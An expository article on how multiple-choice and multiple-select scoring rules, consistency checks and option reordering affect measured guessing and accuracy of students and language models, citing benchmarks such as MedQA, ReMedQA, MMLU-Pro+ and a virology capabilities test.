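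A second example includes deductions that work much like a consistency penalty. In an item from the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used test of mechanics, respondents see a boy on a rope swing and choose which of four forces act on him. For the skill of recognizing the force that keeps him on a curved path, Vignal and colleagues give one point for marking a pull toward the center of the curve and subtract one for marking a push away from it, so a respondent who marks both gets zero. For the skill of knowing that a moving object doesn't need a force in its direction of motion, they subtract ten points for marking such a force. This deduction outweighs any points the other marks could earn, and the resulting negative score is raised to the minimum of zero.

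Vignal and colleagues offer this scheme as a sketch and haven't checked it in interviews with students. It also revealed a flaw in the item. The test offers only five of the 16 possible combinations of forces, and all five include gravity, so every respondent gets full credit for knowing about gravity. The researchers would drop that skill from the item. Even without it, a random pick from the five combinations averages 0.50 over the other three skills, compared with 0.20 under ordinary scoring.

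Scoring one skill at a time may make coupled items easier to write. Several team members felt it was faster and less subjective than the schemes they devised for coupled items in earlier projects.

### Scoring the reasons alone

Another physics test asks for answers and reasons but scores only the reasons. In *Quantifying critical thinking*, Walsh, Quinn and colleagues (2019) ask students to judge two groups' experiments, for instance how well a group's method tested a theory, and then to mark the reasons for their judgement. They don't score the judgement because they consider it less revealing than the reasons, and they don't check whether the two are consistent.

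When Walsh and colleagues watched students take an early version, some students marked all or almost all of the reasons, some looked for keywords, and some weighed each reason carefully. A consistency penalty would have lowered the first group's scores. Walsh and colleagues instead let students mark at most three of the seven to 18 choices in each question. In a second round of interviews, students mostly marked the reason they had already thought of and one or two more.

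Each reason is worth the share of 78 experts who chose it, and a student's total is divided by the highest total possible with the same number of marks. On one question, the two reasons experts chose most often are worth 1 and 0.3. A student who marks both and adds a third reason worth nothing still scores 0.93. The CUE would give a much lower score if the third reason clashed with the answer. The limit of three marks does not discourage the second habit, looking for keywords, and a consistency penalty may encourage it, since matching words is a quick way to find reasons that go together.

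### A guesser who never contradicts itself

In an invented example, an item has four answers, A to D, and four reasons, a to d, one for each answer. Choosing the correct answer, A, earns 0.5 points. Marking reason a earns another 0.5 points, whichever answer the respondent chose. The consistency penalty deducts 0.25 points for each marked reason that doesn't match the chosen answer, but the score can't fall below zero.

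A respondent who picks an answer at random and flips a coin for each reason would average 0.125 points for the answer and 0.25 for the reasons without the penalty, or 0.375 in all. With the penalty, the average depends on the answer picked. If it is A, which happens a quarter of the time, the respondent averages 0.391 points after deductions. If it is one of the others, the only way to score is to mark reason a and no other mismatched reason, and the average is 0.031. Together:

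1/4 × 0.391 + 3/4 × 0.031 = 0.121

Without the minimum, a coin-flipper's average score would be exactly zero. A coin-flipper marks 1.5 mismatched reasons on average, for a penalty of 0.375 points, and earns the same amount on average from the answer and the reasons.

The table compares this with other ways of answering without knowing the subject. In each case the respondent picks one of the four answers at random.

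| Reasons marked | Average without the penalty | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each | 0.375 | 0.121 |
| All four | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| One at random | 0.250 | 0.156 |
| None | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Only the one that matches the answer | 0.250 | 0.250 |

For a respondent who marks everything, the penalty cuts the average score to a tenth of what it was. It has no effect on the respondent in the last row, who picks any answer and marks only its matching reason. That respondent gets a full point one time in four and nothing otherwise, the same as a blind guess on an ordinary four-option item. No blind strategy earns more on this item with the penalty in place.

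Raising the penalty doesn't help against coherent guessing. At 0.5 points per mismatch, the coin-flipper's score falls to 0.047, but the coherent guesser's stays at 0.25. The higher penalty also lowers the score of a respondent who knows the answer and the reason but marks reason b as well, from 0.75 to 0.50.

The penalty detects incoherence rather than ignorance or error. A guesser whose answer and reasons match loses nothing to it. Most of the students who wrongly applied Gauss's law to the sphere with a hole also lose nothing, because their reasons matched their answer. Some of the students who correctly chose superposition are penalized, because they marked reasons that fitted a different answer. In the invented item, a respondent who firmly believes B and marks b gets the same zero as one who picked B at random. *Evaluating item difficulty patterns for assessing student misconceptions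 in science* describes a school test that pairs each answer with a reason, and acknowledges that this format can't identify students who are just guessing. Its remedy is a statistical model of how students of different ability respond to each question, not a different way of scoring the pairs.

One way an item's author can make coherent guessing harder is to offer more answers. On Q3, a student could match several methods to reasons by wording alone, such as direct integration to the integral form of Coulomb's law and multipole expansion to the dipole. If the other methods earn nothing, picking one of the eight at random and marking the reason that sounds right averages (4 + 1.5)/8 = 0.69 points out of five, or 14 percent. With only the first four methods on the list, the same strategy would average 28 percent.

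The other way is to write reasons that a respondent can't match to an answer without knowing the subject. The most valuable reason on Q3, that the point is far from the cube, doesn't name or suggest a method, so someone who goes by wording is likely to miss it. The two graphs of the charged disk are an even better example. Guessers gain less from such items, but the items also penalize people with partial knowledge more, since they may pick the right first graph and then fail to see what it implies for the second.

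A language model is probably closer to the coherent guesser than to the coin-flipper. It writes its answer before it marks the reasons, so it can choose reasons that fit the answer, and language models are good at finding statements that go together even on subjects where they have learned few facts. But the guesser is coherent only within a single item. If it gets the same question again with the options reordered, it may pick a different answer and a different reason that fits.

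## Does asking the same question several ways expose guessing?

A consistency check can also compare a model's answers to several versions of one question. The evaluator reorders the options, replaces distractors or rewords the question, asks each version in a fresh conversation, and withholds credit if the answer changes. This might catch the coherent guesser, because a random choice is unlikely to be the same each time.

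If a blind guesser draws afresh for each of three versions of a four-option item, the chance of being right on all of them is:

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent

A random guesser answers all M versions of a question with n options correctly with probability (1/n)^M. *PEARL* (2026), a benchmark on understanding streamed video, asks each question four times, with the correct option in a different one of the four positions each time, and counts the question only if all four answers are right. A random guesser succeeds on one question in 256 on average. A model that always answers C gets exactly one version of every question right, so it scores zero.

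The earlier model, which knows 60 percent of 200 questions, scores 0.70 with blind guesses. If it must answer three versions of a question correctly to get credit, it scores 0.60 + 0.40/64 = 0.606. The chance formula also recovers 0.60, without extra queries, but lucky guesses give the corrected score a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the three-version score.

### Five questions in three versions

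In this invented example, K is the key, and X and Y are distractors. Each letter stands for the content of an option, regardless of its position in the list.

| Question | Original | Reordered | Reworded | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | K | K | 1 |
| 2 | K | K | X | 2/3 |
| 3 | K | X | K | 2/3 |
| 4 | K | X | Y | 1/3 |
| 5 | X | X | X | 0 |

R is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, A is the model's accuracy on the original versions, and B is the share of questions with R = 1. The last column of the next table shows what a random guesser can expect on four-option items.

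| Metric | Formula | Example | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | A | 0.80 | 0.250 |
| Mean over versions | Average of R | 0.53 | 0.250 |
| Majority voting | Share of questions with R > 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.156 |
| Every version right | B | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy | A × (1 − (A − B)) | 0.32 | 0.191 |
| Same answer throughout | Share of questions with one answer in all versions | 0.40 | 0.063 |

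Averaging over versions does not lower the score expected from guessing. It also hides how consistent a model is. As Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, a mean of 0.5 can come from a model that always gets the same half of the questions right, or from one that gets every question right half the time. Giving credit only when a model answers every version of a question correctly separates the two.

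*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) introduces Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy (CoRA), which has two component scores. Bare-Minimum-Consistency Accuracy is the share of questions with R at or above a chosen level, and at level 1 it equals B. The Consistency Index is 1 − (A − B), which is 0.40 in the example. CoRA is the index multiplied by ordinary accuracy.

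Under this formula, a random guesser's score falls only from 0.25 to 0.19. The formula can also lower a model's score when the model improves. A model with A = 0.60 and B = 0.10 gets a CoRA score of 0.30. If it then answers 80 percent of the original questions correctly (A = 0.80) and B stays the same, its score falls to 0.24. B alone is easier to interpret and removes more of the credit for guessing.

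### What happened to the scores

Cavalin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small medical models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from American medical licensing exams. Each question had 26 altered versions.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Every version right | Consistency Index | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
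| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

MedLlama3 falls behind BioMedical Llama3 when the score includes consistency. BioMistral gets fewer questions right than either model in every version, but it has a higher index because its low accuracy leaves less room for a gap between A and B.

They also tested four general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, the school-science benchmark ARC-Challenge, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest drop was Llama 3.1 8B's on ARC-Challenge, from 0.72 to 0.25. The model answered only 7 percent of the questions correctly in every version. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was the only large one.

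The 26 versions vary in difficulty. Some shuffle the options or replace a distractor with "none of the above", while others keep only the correct answer and one or two distractors. A random guesser would average 33 percent over the whole set, compared with 20 percent on the original questions. This helps explain why BioMistral's mean over versions was 0.58, well above its ordinary accuracy. Its mean on the ten versions with five options was 0.43.

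Requiring 26 right answers also heavily penalizes a model that knows the answer but occasionally gets it wrong. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each version correctly would get credit for only 26 percent of the questions. B therefore depends on the number of versions, so readers can't compare it between benchmarks that use different numbers of them.

### Right every time, or the same every time

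*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) measures correctness and agreement separately. It presents questions from three medical test collections in seven forms. Besides the original, one form moves the correct answer to position D, one removes the option letters, and one uses Roman numerals. Another asks for the three incorrect options, and another replaces the correct answer with "None of the provided options". In the last, the model has to write its own answer without any options. ReAcc is the share of questions the model answers correctly in all seven forms, and ReCon is the share it answers the same way in all seven, right or wrong.

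| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same accuracy, but their ReAcc differs by 8.5 points. The gap between ReCon and ReAcc is roughly the share of questions on which a model repeated the same wrong answer every time, about 5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 8 percent for Llama 3 8B. Medical training didn't make models more reliable.

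Much of the lost credit probably has little to do with guessing. When a model changed its answer in only one form, that form usually omitted the key, asked for the incorrect options or required a written answer. These are different tasks, just as a doctor might recognize the right drug in a list but fail to recall its name.

ReCon treats a question the same whether one of its seven answers changes or six do. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) uses a less strict measure, the share of all pairs of versions with matching answers. In the five-question example, this share is 0.53. *SCORE* tests each model with ten prompts, with the options reordered, and with five random seeds, which change the random sampling used to generate the model's answers.

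More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but not always. Across the reordered versions of MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B was 9.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B, though both had a consistency rate of 76 percent. Qwen2 7B had low accuracy but the highest consistency across random seeds, at 92.5 percent, so an evaluator who rewarded only consistency would have favored it.

### Repeating the question word for word

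Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, link consistency to guessing by comparing a model with an imaginary oracle that guesses right at a fixed rate. An oracle that is right 99 percent of the time almost always gives at least nine right answers in ten tries. They therefore ask each question ten times in identical form and call the model "sure" if at least nine answers match, whether or not they are right. A random guesser would meet this threshold on about one in 8,500 four-option questions.

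The table shows results for two of the 26 models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. An unsure answer counts as right if the correct answer is among the most frequent choices.

| Model and temperature | Sure, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Sure, wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | 43% | 18% | 29% | 10% | 59.0% |
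| Llama 3 8B, 1.0 | 10% | 47% | 43% | 1% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 1% | 1% | 18% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78% | 2% | 4% | 16% | 80.5% |

Raising the temperature cut the share of questions on which Llama 3 8B counted as sure from 53 to 11 percent. The model was unchanged, so the drop can't reflect a loss of knowledge. At the higher temperature, the correct answer was still among its most frequent answers on 57 percent of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B counted as sure on almost every question, including nearly all the ones it got wrong.

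The low odds of a random guesser being right every time assume that each answer is an independent draw. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, even when it is guessing. With four options, a blind guess would then be right ten times out of ten on a quarter of the questions. Because the options stay in the same order, a model that tends to choose C would also be counted as confident. Reordering the options exposes that tendency, so it is a better test of guessing than repeating the same prompt.

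### Does an unstable answer mean a guess?

More recent models also change their answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20 percent of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23 percent, although their accuracy was 82 and 84 percent. When prompted to reason before answering, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on only 13 percent, and its accuracy rose to 89 percent. Some of its unstable answers were therefore on questions it could solve by reasoning first.

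The earlier example of three models that tie at 50 percent shows how a strict rule scores different kinds of knowledge. The evaluator now asks every question in three orders and gives credit only if all three answers are right.

| How the model answers | Ordinary accuracy | All three orders right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a third of the answers, guesses blindly on the rest | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Always rules out two options, then picks at random | 0.50 | 0.13 |
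| Follows a cue in the options' wording that is right half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The consistency penalty removes the credit for blind guesses, but it also removes most of the credit for ruling out options. The model with no knowledge of the subject scores highest because the cue it relies on moves with the text of the options, so its answers stay consistent.

An evaluator can't tell from a model's unstable answers alone whether it knows part of the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers changed mostly where a model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. A model with partial knowledge would show this pattern if it had narrowed the choice to two options, but so would a model with no idea of the answer. An evaluator would need to see the probabilities of the remaining options to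 tell these cases apart.

A stable answer can also be a misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to questions that models had got wrong. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models than in smaller ones, while errors that stayed the same were about as common or slightly more common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA Diamond question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

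Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers to the same question from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 77 percent of the time with reasoning and 65 percent without. Wrong answers picked at random from three distractors would match a third of the time. Matching wrong answers get full marks on a measure of agreement unless the evaluator also requires answers to be correct, in which case they get none.

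Stable cues are the more serious problem because they can earn credit under every rule. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option gives the same answer however the options are ordered. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the four options, the program gets every version right on a quarter of the questions. Reordering the options therefore cannot lower the chance floor against the best blind strategy below 25 percent.

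Replacing the distractors does more to expose guessing. If each of the three versions has three new distractors, the program succeeds only when the key comes first alphabetically among all ten options, which happens a tenth of the time. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three strong models only the options, without the question. The models typically got 40 to 50 percent right, but their ReAcc was between 0.6 and 9.8 percent. Part of this drop is built into the test, because one form removes the key, along with any cue in its wording.

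### What repetition costs

Penalizing contradictory selections within a question takes only one query per question, but someone must decide which selections contradict each other. Reordering the options is easy to automate but multiplies the queries. With four options, it takes four queries to put the correct answer in each position and 24 to cover every order. Nalbandyan and colleagues limited their framework to three datasets because of the computation required.

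If credit requires every version to be right, an evaluator can ask fewer versions by stopping at the first wrong answer. An evaluator can also repeat only doubtful questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, found that the gap between a video model's leading options in a single pass was a good guide to which answers would change. Reordering changed 90 percent of answers in the fifth of questions with the smallest gap, compared with 49 percent in the rest. Selecting questions this way requires access to the model's probabilities. It also skips confident answers, so it won't catch a model that confidently follows a cue.

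If the goal is only to estimate how much a model knows, asking new questions may be a better use of queries than repeating old ones. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of a large pool of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With 800 queries, an evaluator can ask 200 questions in four orders each or 800 questions once each. After the chance correction, and including the variation from which questions are drawn, the estimate of the model's knowledge has a standard deviation of 3.5 points with 200 questions and 2.2 with 800. Repetition makes more sense when questions are scarce or when the evaluator wants to know which answers are dependable.

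Asking the same question several ways may not be worth the extra runs if the goal is to rank models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared ordinary scoring with a rule that gave credit only if the model answered correctly under every rotation of the answer options, and the models ranked in broadly the same order.

### Combining the two on multiple-select items

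An evaluator could score each version of a multiple-select item with partial credit and a penalty for contradictions, then keep the lowest score. On the earlier item with the key {A, C}, under plus/minus scoring with a minimum of zero, a guesser who marks one option at random averages 0.25 points on a single version. Over three versions, the guesser earns credit only by marking a correct option every time, so the average falls to 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625. A coin-flipper's average falls from 0.1875 to 0.015.

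A model that selects only A on every version keeps its half point, whereas requiring an exact match on every version would give it nothing. Taking the lowest score therefore preserves credit for consistent partial knowledge, though a model that switches between A and a distractor can still score zero.

The alphabetical program still scores 0.25 under this rule unless the distractors change between versions. Changing them means the author has to check again which options contradict each other.

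## How do language models perform on multiple-select questions?

Current language models get noticeably fewer questions right when several options are correct. *Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions* (Ran, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ten years of the Chinese entrance exam for postgraduate study in clinical medicine. The models were the American GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.6 Flash and the Chinese Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Doubao Seed-2.1-pro. Each answered 1,344 single-answer items and 300 multiple-select items in two languages.

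The models got 96.75 percent of the single-answer items right and 84.23 percent of the multiple-select ones under exact match. After adjusting for model, language, subject and exam year, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, and it was similar for all five models and both languages.

Arithmetically, this gap cannot be the credit that lucky guesses added to the single-answer score.

### How much of the gap is luck?

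If the single-answer items have four options, the chance formula lowers the score from 96.75 to 95.7 percent, so lucky guesses add about 1.1 points. With five options, they would add 0.8.

The multiple-select items have four options each, so a blind guess at one of the 15 possible non-empty answers succeeds 6.7 percent of the time. Correcting for this with the same formula lowers the score from 84.23 percent to 83.1, so luck again adds about 1.1 points. A guess is less likely to succeed in this format, but the models fail more often and so have more items on which a lucky guess can raise the score. Correcting both scores for guessing leaves the gap between them almost unchanged, at 12.6 points.

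A better explanation is that a multiple-select item asks for more. Across their 3,000 answers to these items, the models made 12,000 judgements about single options and got 541 of them wrong, which is an accuracy of 95.5 percent. If mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all four options right this often:

0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955 = 0.83

That is close to the 84 percent that the models scored. Option by option, they did about as well as on the single-answer items, but under exact match a mistake on one option lost the whole question. On a single-answer item, a model can be unsure about two options and still pick the right one, because it only has to decide which is better.

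Exact-match scores also depend strongly on the number of options. By the same calculation, a model with 95.5 percent accuracy per option would get 63 percent of ten-option items right and 50 percent of 15-option items. A model can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks with different numbers of options, even if it judges single options equally well on both.

The two medical sets also contain different questions. Ran and colleagues adjusted for subject and year, but the multiple-select questions could still cover harder material. An evaluator would have to ask the same questions in both formats to separate the effect of format from that of content.

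### Do models leave out too much or mark too much?

Raw counts suggest the medical models were too cautious. In 8.17 percent of answers, they left out correct options without marking a distractor, and in 6.70 percent they included every correct option but also marked distractors. The remaining wrong answers, about 0.9 percent of all answers, presumably contain both mistakes.

The items had an average of 2.79 correct options and only 1.21 distractors, so a model that misjudged every option at the same rate would leave out about 2.3 correct options for each distractor it marked. Ran and colleagues therefore divided the number of mistakes of each kind by the number of chances to make them.

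| Mistake | Chances | Times it happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a correct option | 8,380 | 299 | 3.57% |
| Marking a distractor | 3,620 | 242 | 6.69% |

The five models were almost twice as likely to mark a given distractor as to leave out a given correct option. They didn't differ detectably from one another in this respect.

Models could show this pattern without being careless. About 70 percent of the options on these items are correct, so a respondent who can't decide about an option will be right more often by marking it. Always marking in that case is the best policy under exact match, and it means that all of the respondent's mistakes are on distractors. Dividing errors by the number of chances to make them corrects for there being more correct options to miss, but respondents still have a reason to mark more when most options are correct.

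Combining the models helped a little. Using the Chinese answers, Ran and colleagues marked an option whenever at least three of the five models had chosen it. This method got 89 percent of the 300 questions right, six more questions than the best single model, which got 87 percent. They put the upper limit for combining these five models at 96 percent.

### An older benchmark with the opposite result

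In 2025, Xu and colleagues found that models mark too few options. Their benchmark has 1,604 questions made from reading-comprehension tests and collections of news articles, event reports, toxic comments, biomedical papers and European laws. Most questions ask which labels fit a text, and many offer 15 options. Every question has at least two correct options, and the models are told this in the instructions.

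The table shows five of the results. Precision is the share of marked options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the respondent marked. The last column is the average number of options marked minus the number in the key.

| Respondent | Exact match | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall | Options over or under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 73.9% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
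| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 75.2% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 71.1% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 55.6% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| People without expertise | 17.9% | 45.0% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact match of the 27 models, and GPT-4.1 had the highest Jaccard index. Their exact-match scores differ by 1.3 points, which is well within sampling error for about 1,600 questions, so the two models are better described as tied. The metrics do disagree in the last two rows. Llama 3.1 70B and the human participants matched the key equally often, but Llama's answers overlapped with it more because the options it marked were usually correct.

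Most of the models marked too few options, and the shortfall grew with the number of correct options. Claude 3 Sonnet chose the right number of options most often, but did so on only 48 percent of questions. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that models stop too early because developers train and test them mainly on questions with one right answer.

Unlike the medical exam result, this result holds after dividing the number of errors of each type by the number of chances to make them. o3 left out about 19 percent of the correct options. Based on its precision, it marked roughly one distractor for every seven correct options it found. Because the questions offer more distractors than correct options, this means it marked only about 7 percent of the distractors.

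The two studies used different models and different subjects, but the answer keys alone could explain the reversal. On the medical exam most options are correct, so a sensible respondent would mark an option when in doubt, whereas in the older benchmark only about a third are correct, so a sensible respondent would leave it blank. Benchmark designers therefore can't set a penalty by assuming that models generally mark too many options or too few.

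### What the format adds to the difficulty

Xu and colleagues also tried several ways of asking the questions, using three models whose exact match averaged 33 percent. Telling the models how many options were correct for each question raised that to 54 percent. Telling them only the average number of correct options across the benchmark lowered exact match to 27 percent. When told to consider each option separately, the models marked even fewer options and scored 30.5 percent.

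The most useful comparison split each question into several single-answer questions. For example, a question with three correct options and six distractors became three questions, each with a different correct option and all six distractors. A model got credit only if it answered all three correctly. The average score rose to 45.5 percent.

Luck can't explain the improvement, because a blind guesser would get all three single-answer questions right one time in 343, and would match the original key one time in 502 if all sets of two or more options were equally likely. So the models could often pick each correct option over the distractors but failed to select exactly the right set when all the options appeared together. This added difficulty alone can lower scores after a switch to multiple-select items, even if none of the original correct answers were guesses.

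The smaller models' scores varied with the method used to extract their answers, even though their knowledge stayed the same. When the evaluators selected every option whose letter the model gave a probability above a threshold, Phi3-7B, a small open model from Microsoft, matched the answer key on 3 percent of questions. When they asked it a yes-or-no question about each option instead, it matched on 25 percent. Xu and colleagues then developed a procedure that picks the most probable option, removes it from the list and asks again, until the model prefers "none of the above" or a confidence threshold stops the process. With this procedure, the model matched on 29 percent.

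The yes-or-no method failed badly with another small model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, which accepted almost every option. The model's recall rose from 46 to 90 percent, but its precision fell to 40 percent and its exact match fell from 8.9 to 0.1 percent. Its Jaccard index stayed at 40 percent. That metric only lightly penalizes marking every option, which would score roughly 37 percent on the five sources with a fixed number of options.

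### Half credit on actuarial cases

*INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) is a more recent benchmark of exam questions for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. One part has 1,149 multiple-select questions about long case files. The instructions tell the model to mark at least two options and warn that only a perfect answer earns credit, but the paper also reports how the same answers score with partial credit.

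Chen and colleagues then rescored the answers, giving half a point for a partly correct selection. All nine models scored higher, as any model with a partly correct answer must, because the new rule never takes points away. The increases differed enough to change which model ranked first.

The share of answers that earned half a point is twice the increase. The table lists this share and the share that earned nothing.

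| Model | Exact match | With half credit | Answers earning half | Answers earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55.5% | 69.5% | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3% | 64.3% | 16.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | 58.1% | 28.4% | 27.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 43.3% | 57.5% | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
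| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.8% | 37.7% | 25.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.2% | 20.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 16.7% | 30.6% | 27.8% | 55.5% |

GPT-5.5's lead of 0.8 points under exact match is too small to mean much on 1,149 questions. Gemini's lead of 5.2 points under half credit is harder to attribute to chance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models err more often by marking too few options than by marking wrong ones. Their description of the rule doesn't specify whether marking a distractor forfeits the half point, and whether their numbers support the conclusion depends on this. Marking one probably does forfeit it, because otherwise the last column would count only answers with no correct option. GPT-5.5 would then have given such answers on more than a quarter of the questions, even though it had to mark at least two options each time.

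If selecting a distractor forfeits the half point, the fourth column counts answers that only omitted correct options, and the fifth counts answers with at least one distractor, along with any unusable output. The general conclusion then doesn't hold, because omissions are clearly more common for only two of the nine models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. For GPT-5.5 and three of the weaker models, answers in the fifth column are clearly more common.

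Half credit also brings back a reward for guessing. In Chen and colleagues' example question, six of the eight options are correct. A guesser who marks two at random has a 54 percent chance of picking two correct ones, and so would earn 0.27 points on average, compared with zero under exact match. The weakest models' gains of 10 to 20 points may include some credit from guessing, but how much depends on how many options are correct in the other questions.

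As with the rescored dental exams, these answers can't show how the models would do if the instructions stated the new rule. A model told about half credit might leave out doubtful options to keep the half point.

On the case questions, too, the effect of the format is hard to separate from other difficulties. GPT-5.5 got 93.3 percent of the benchmark's single-answer knowledge questions right, 37 points more than it scored on the cases. Part of that drop must come from the case files, which average 58,000 tokens. On a sample, five people with actuarial training dropped only from 84.4 percent on the knowledge questions to 79.6 percent on the cases.

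### Adding a "both are correct" option

*MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) was an early attempt to allow two right answers within the single-answer format. It added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options each. In 3,718 of the modified questions, X and Y were both correct, so the new option became the correct answer. One of the two was wrong in 2,124 questions, and both were wrong in 2,029.

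All six models scored lower than on the original benchmark. The average drop ranged from 7.5 points for o1-preview to 14.3 for GPT-4o, and every model did worst on the questions where both answers were correct.

The drop is a very poor measure of guessing. Going from ten options to eleven lowers a blind guesser's expected score from 10 to 9.1 percent, which can't account for GPT-4o's 14-point drop. A bigger cause is that models had to give up an answer that was correct in the original test. One question asks what number multiplied by 4 equals 36, and its options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Four of the six models plainly solved the problem but lost the point because they chose 9 instead of the more complete option the test required.

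The new options also make it possible to beat random guessing without knowing the subject, because they are correct in 47 percent of the questions that include one. A program that always picked "both" when it was available, and otherwise guessed among ten options, would score about 34 percent on the whole benchmark. Adding such options can therefore make a benchmark easier to guess even as it becomes harder for models that know the subject.

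Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked whether models picked "both" indiscriminately by dividing the number of correct pairs each model identified by the number of false pairs it chose. The ratio was 10.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. Always choosing "both" would give a ratio of 0.9, so none of the models was simply doing that.

### Exact match in a safety test

Developers also use multiple-select questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, to judge whether a model is dangerous. The test measures practical laboratory knowledge that could help legitimate researchers or people planning harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

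According to SecureBio, a model must select all the correct answers in the multiple-select version. The biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) use this format with four to ten true-or-false statements per question. Someone who flips a coin for each statement would get a question right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. If the virology test has the same range, coin-flipping would score between 0.1 and 6.3 percent on average, depending on the mix of questions.

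| Respondent | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

In April 2026, SecureBio evaluated the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. Code World Model, an open model, performed only about as well as the experts, according to its *Preparedness Report* (2026).

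Small differences in the table mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026 to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful differences in capability.

The experts' average of 22.1 percent probably understates how much they knew. They answered questions from their own areas of expertise, and for static biology tests of this kind experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, an expert who judged 81 percent of statements correctly would get that score, and Mythos 5.1's 58 percent would correspond to 93 percent of statements.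 The 36-point gap in exact-match scores would then reflect a 12-point gap in accuracy on individual statements.

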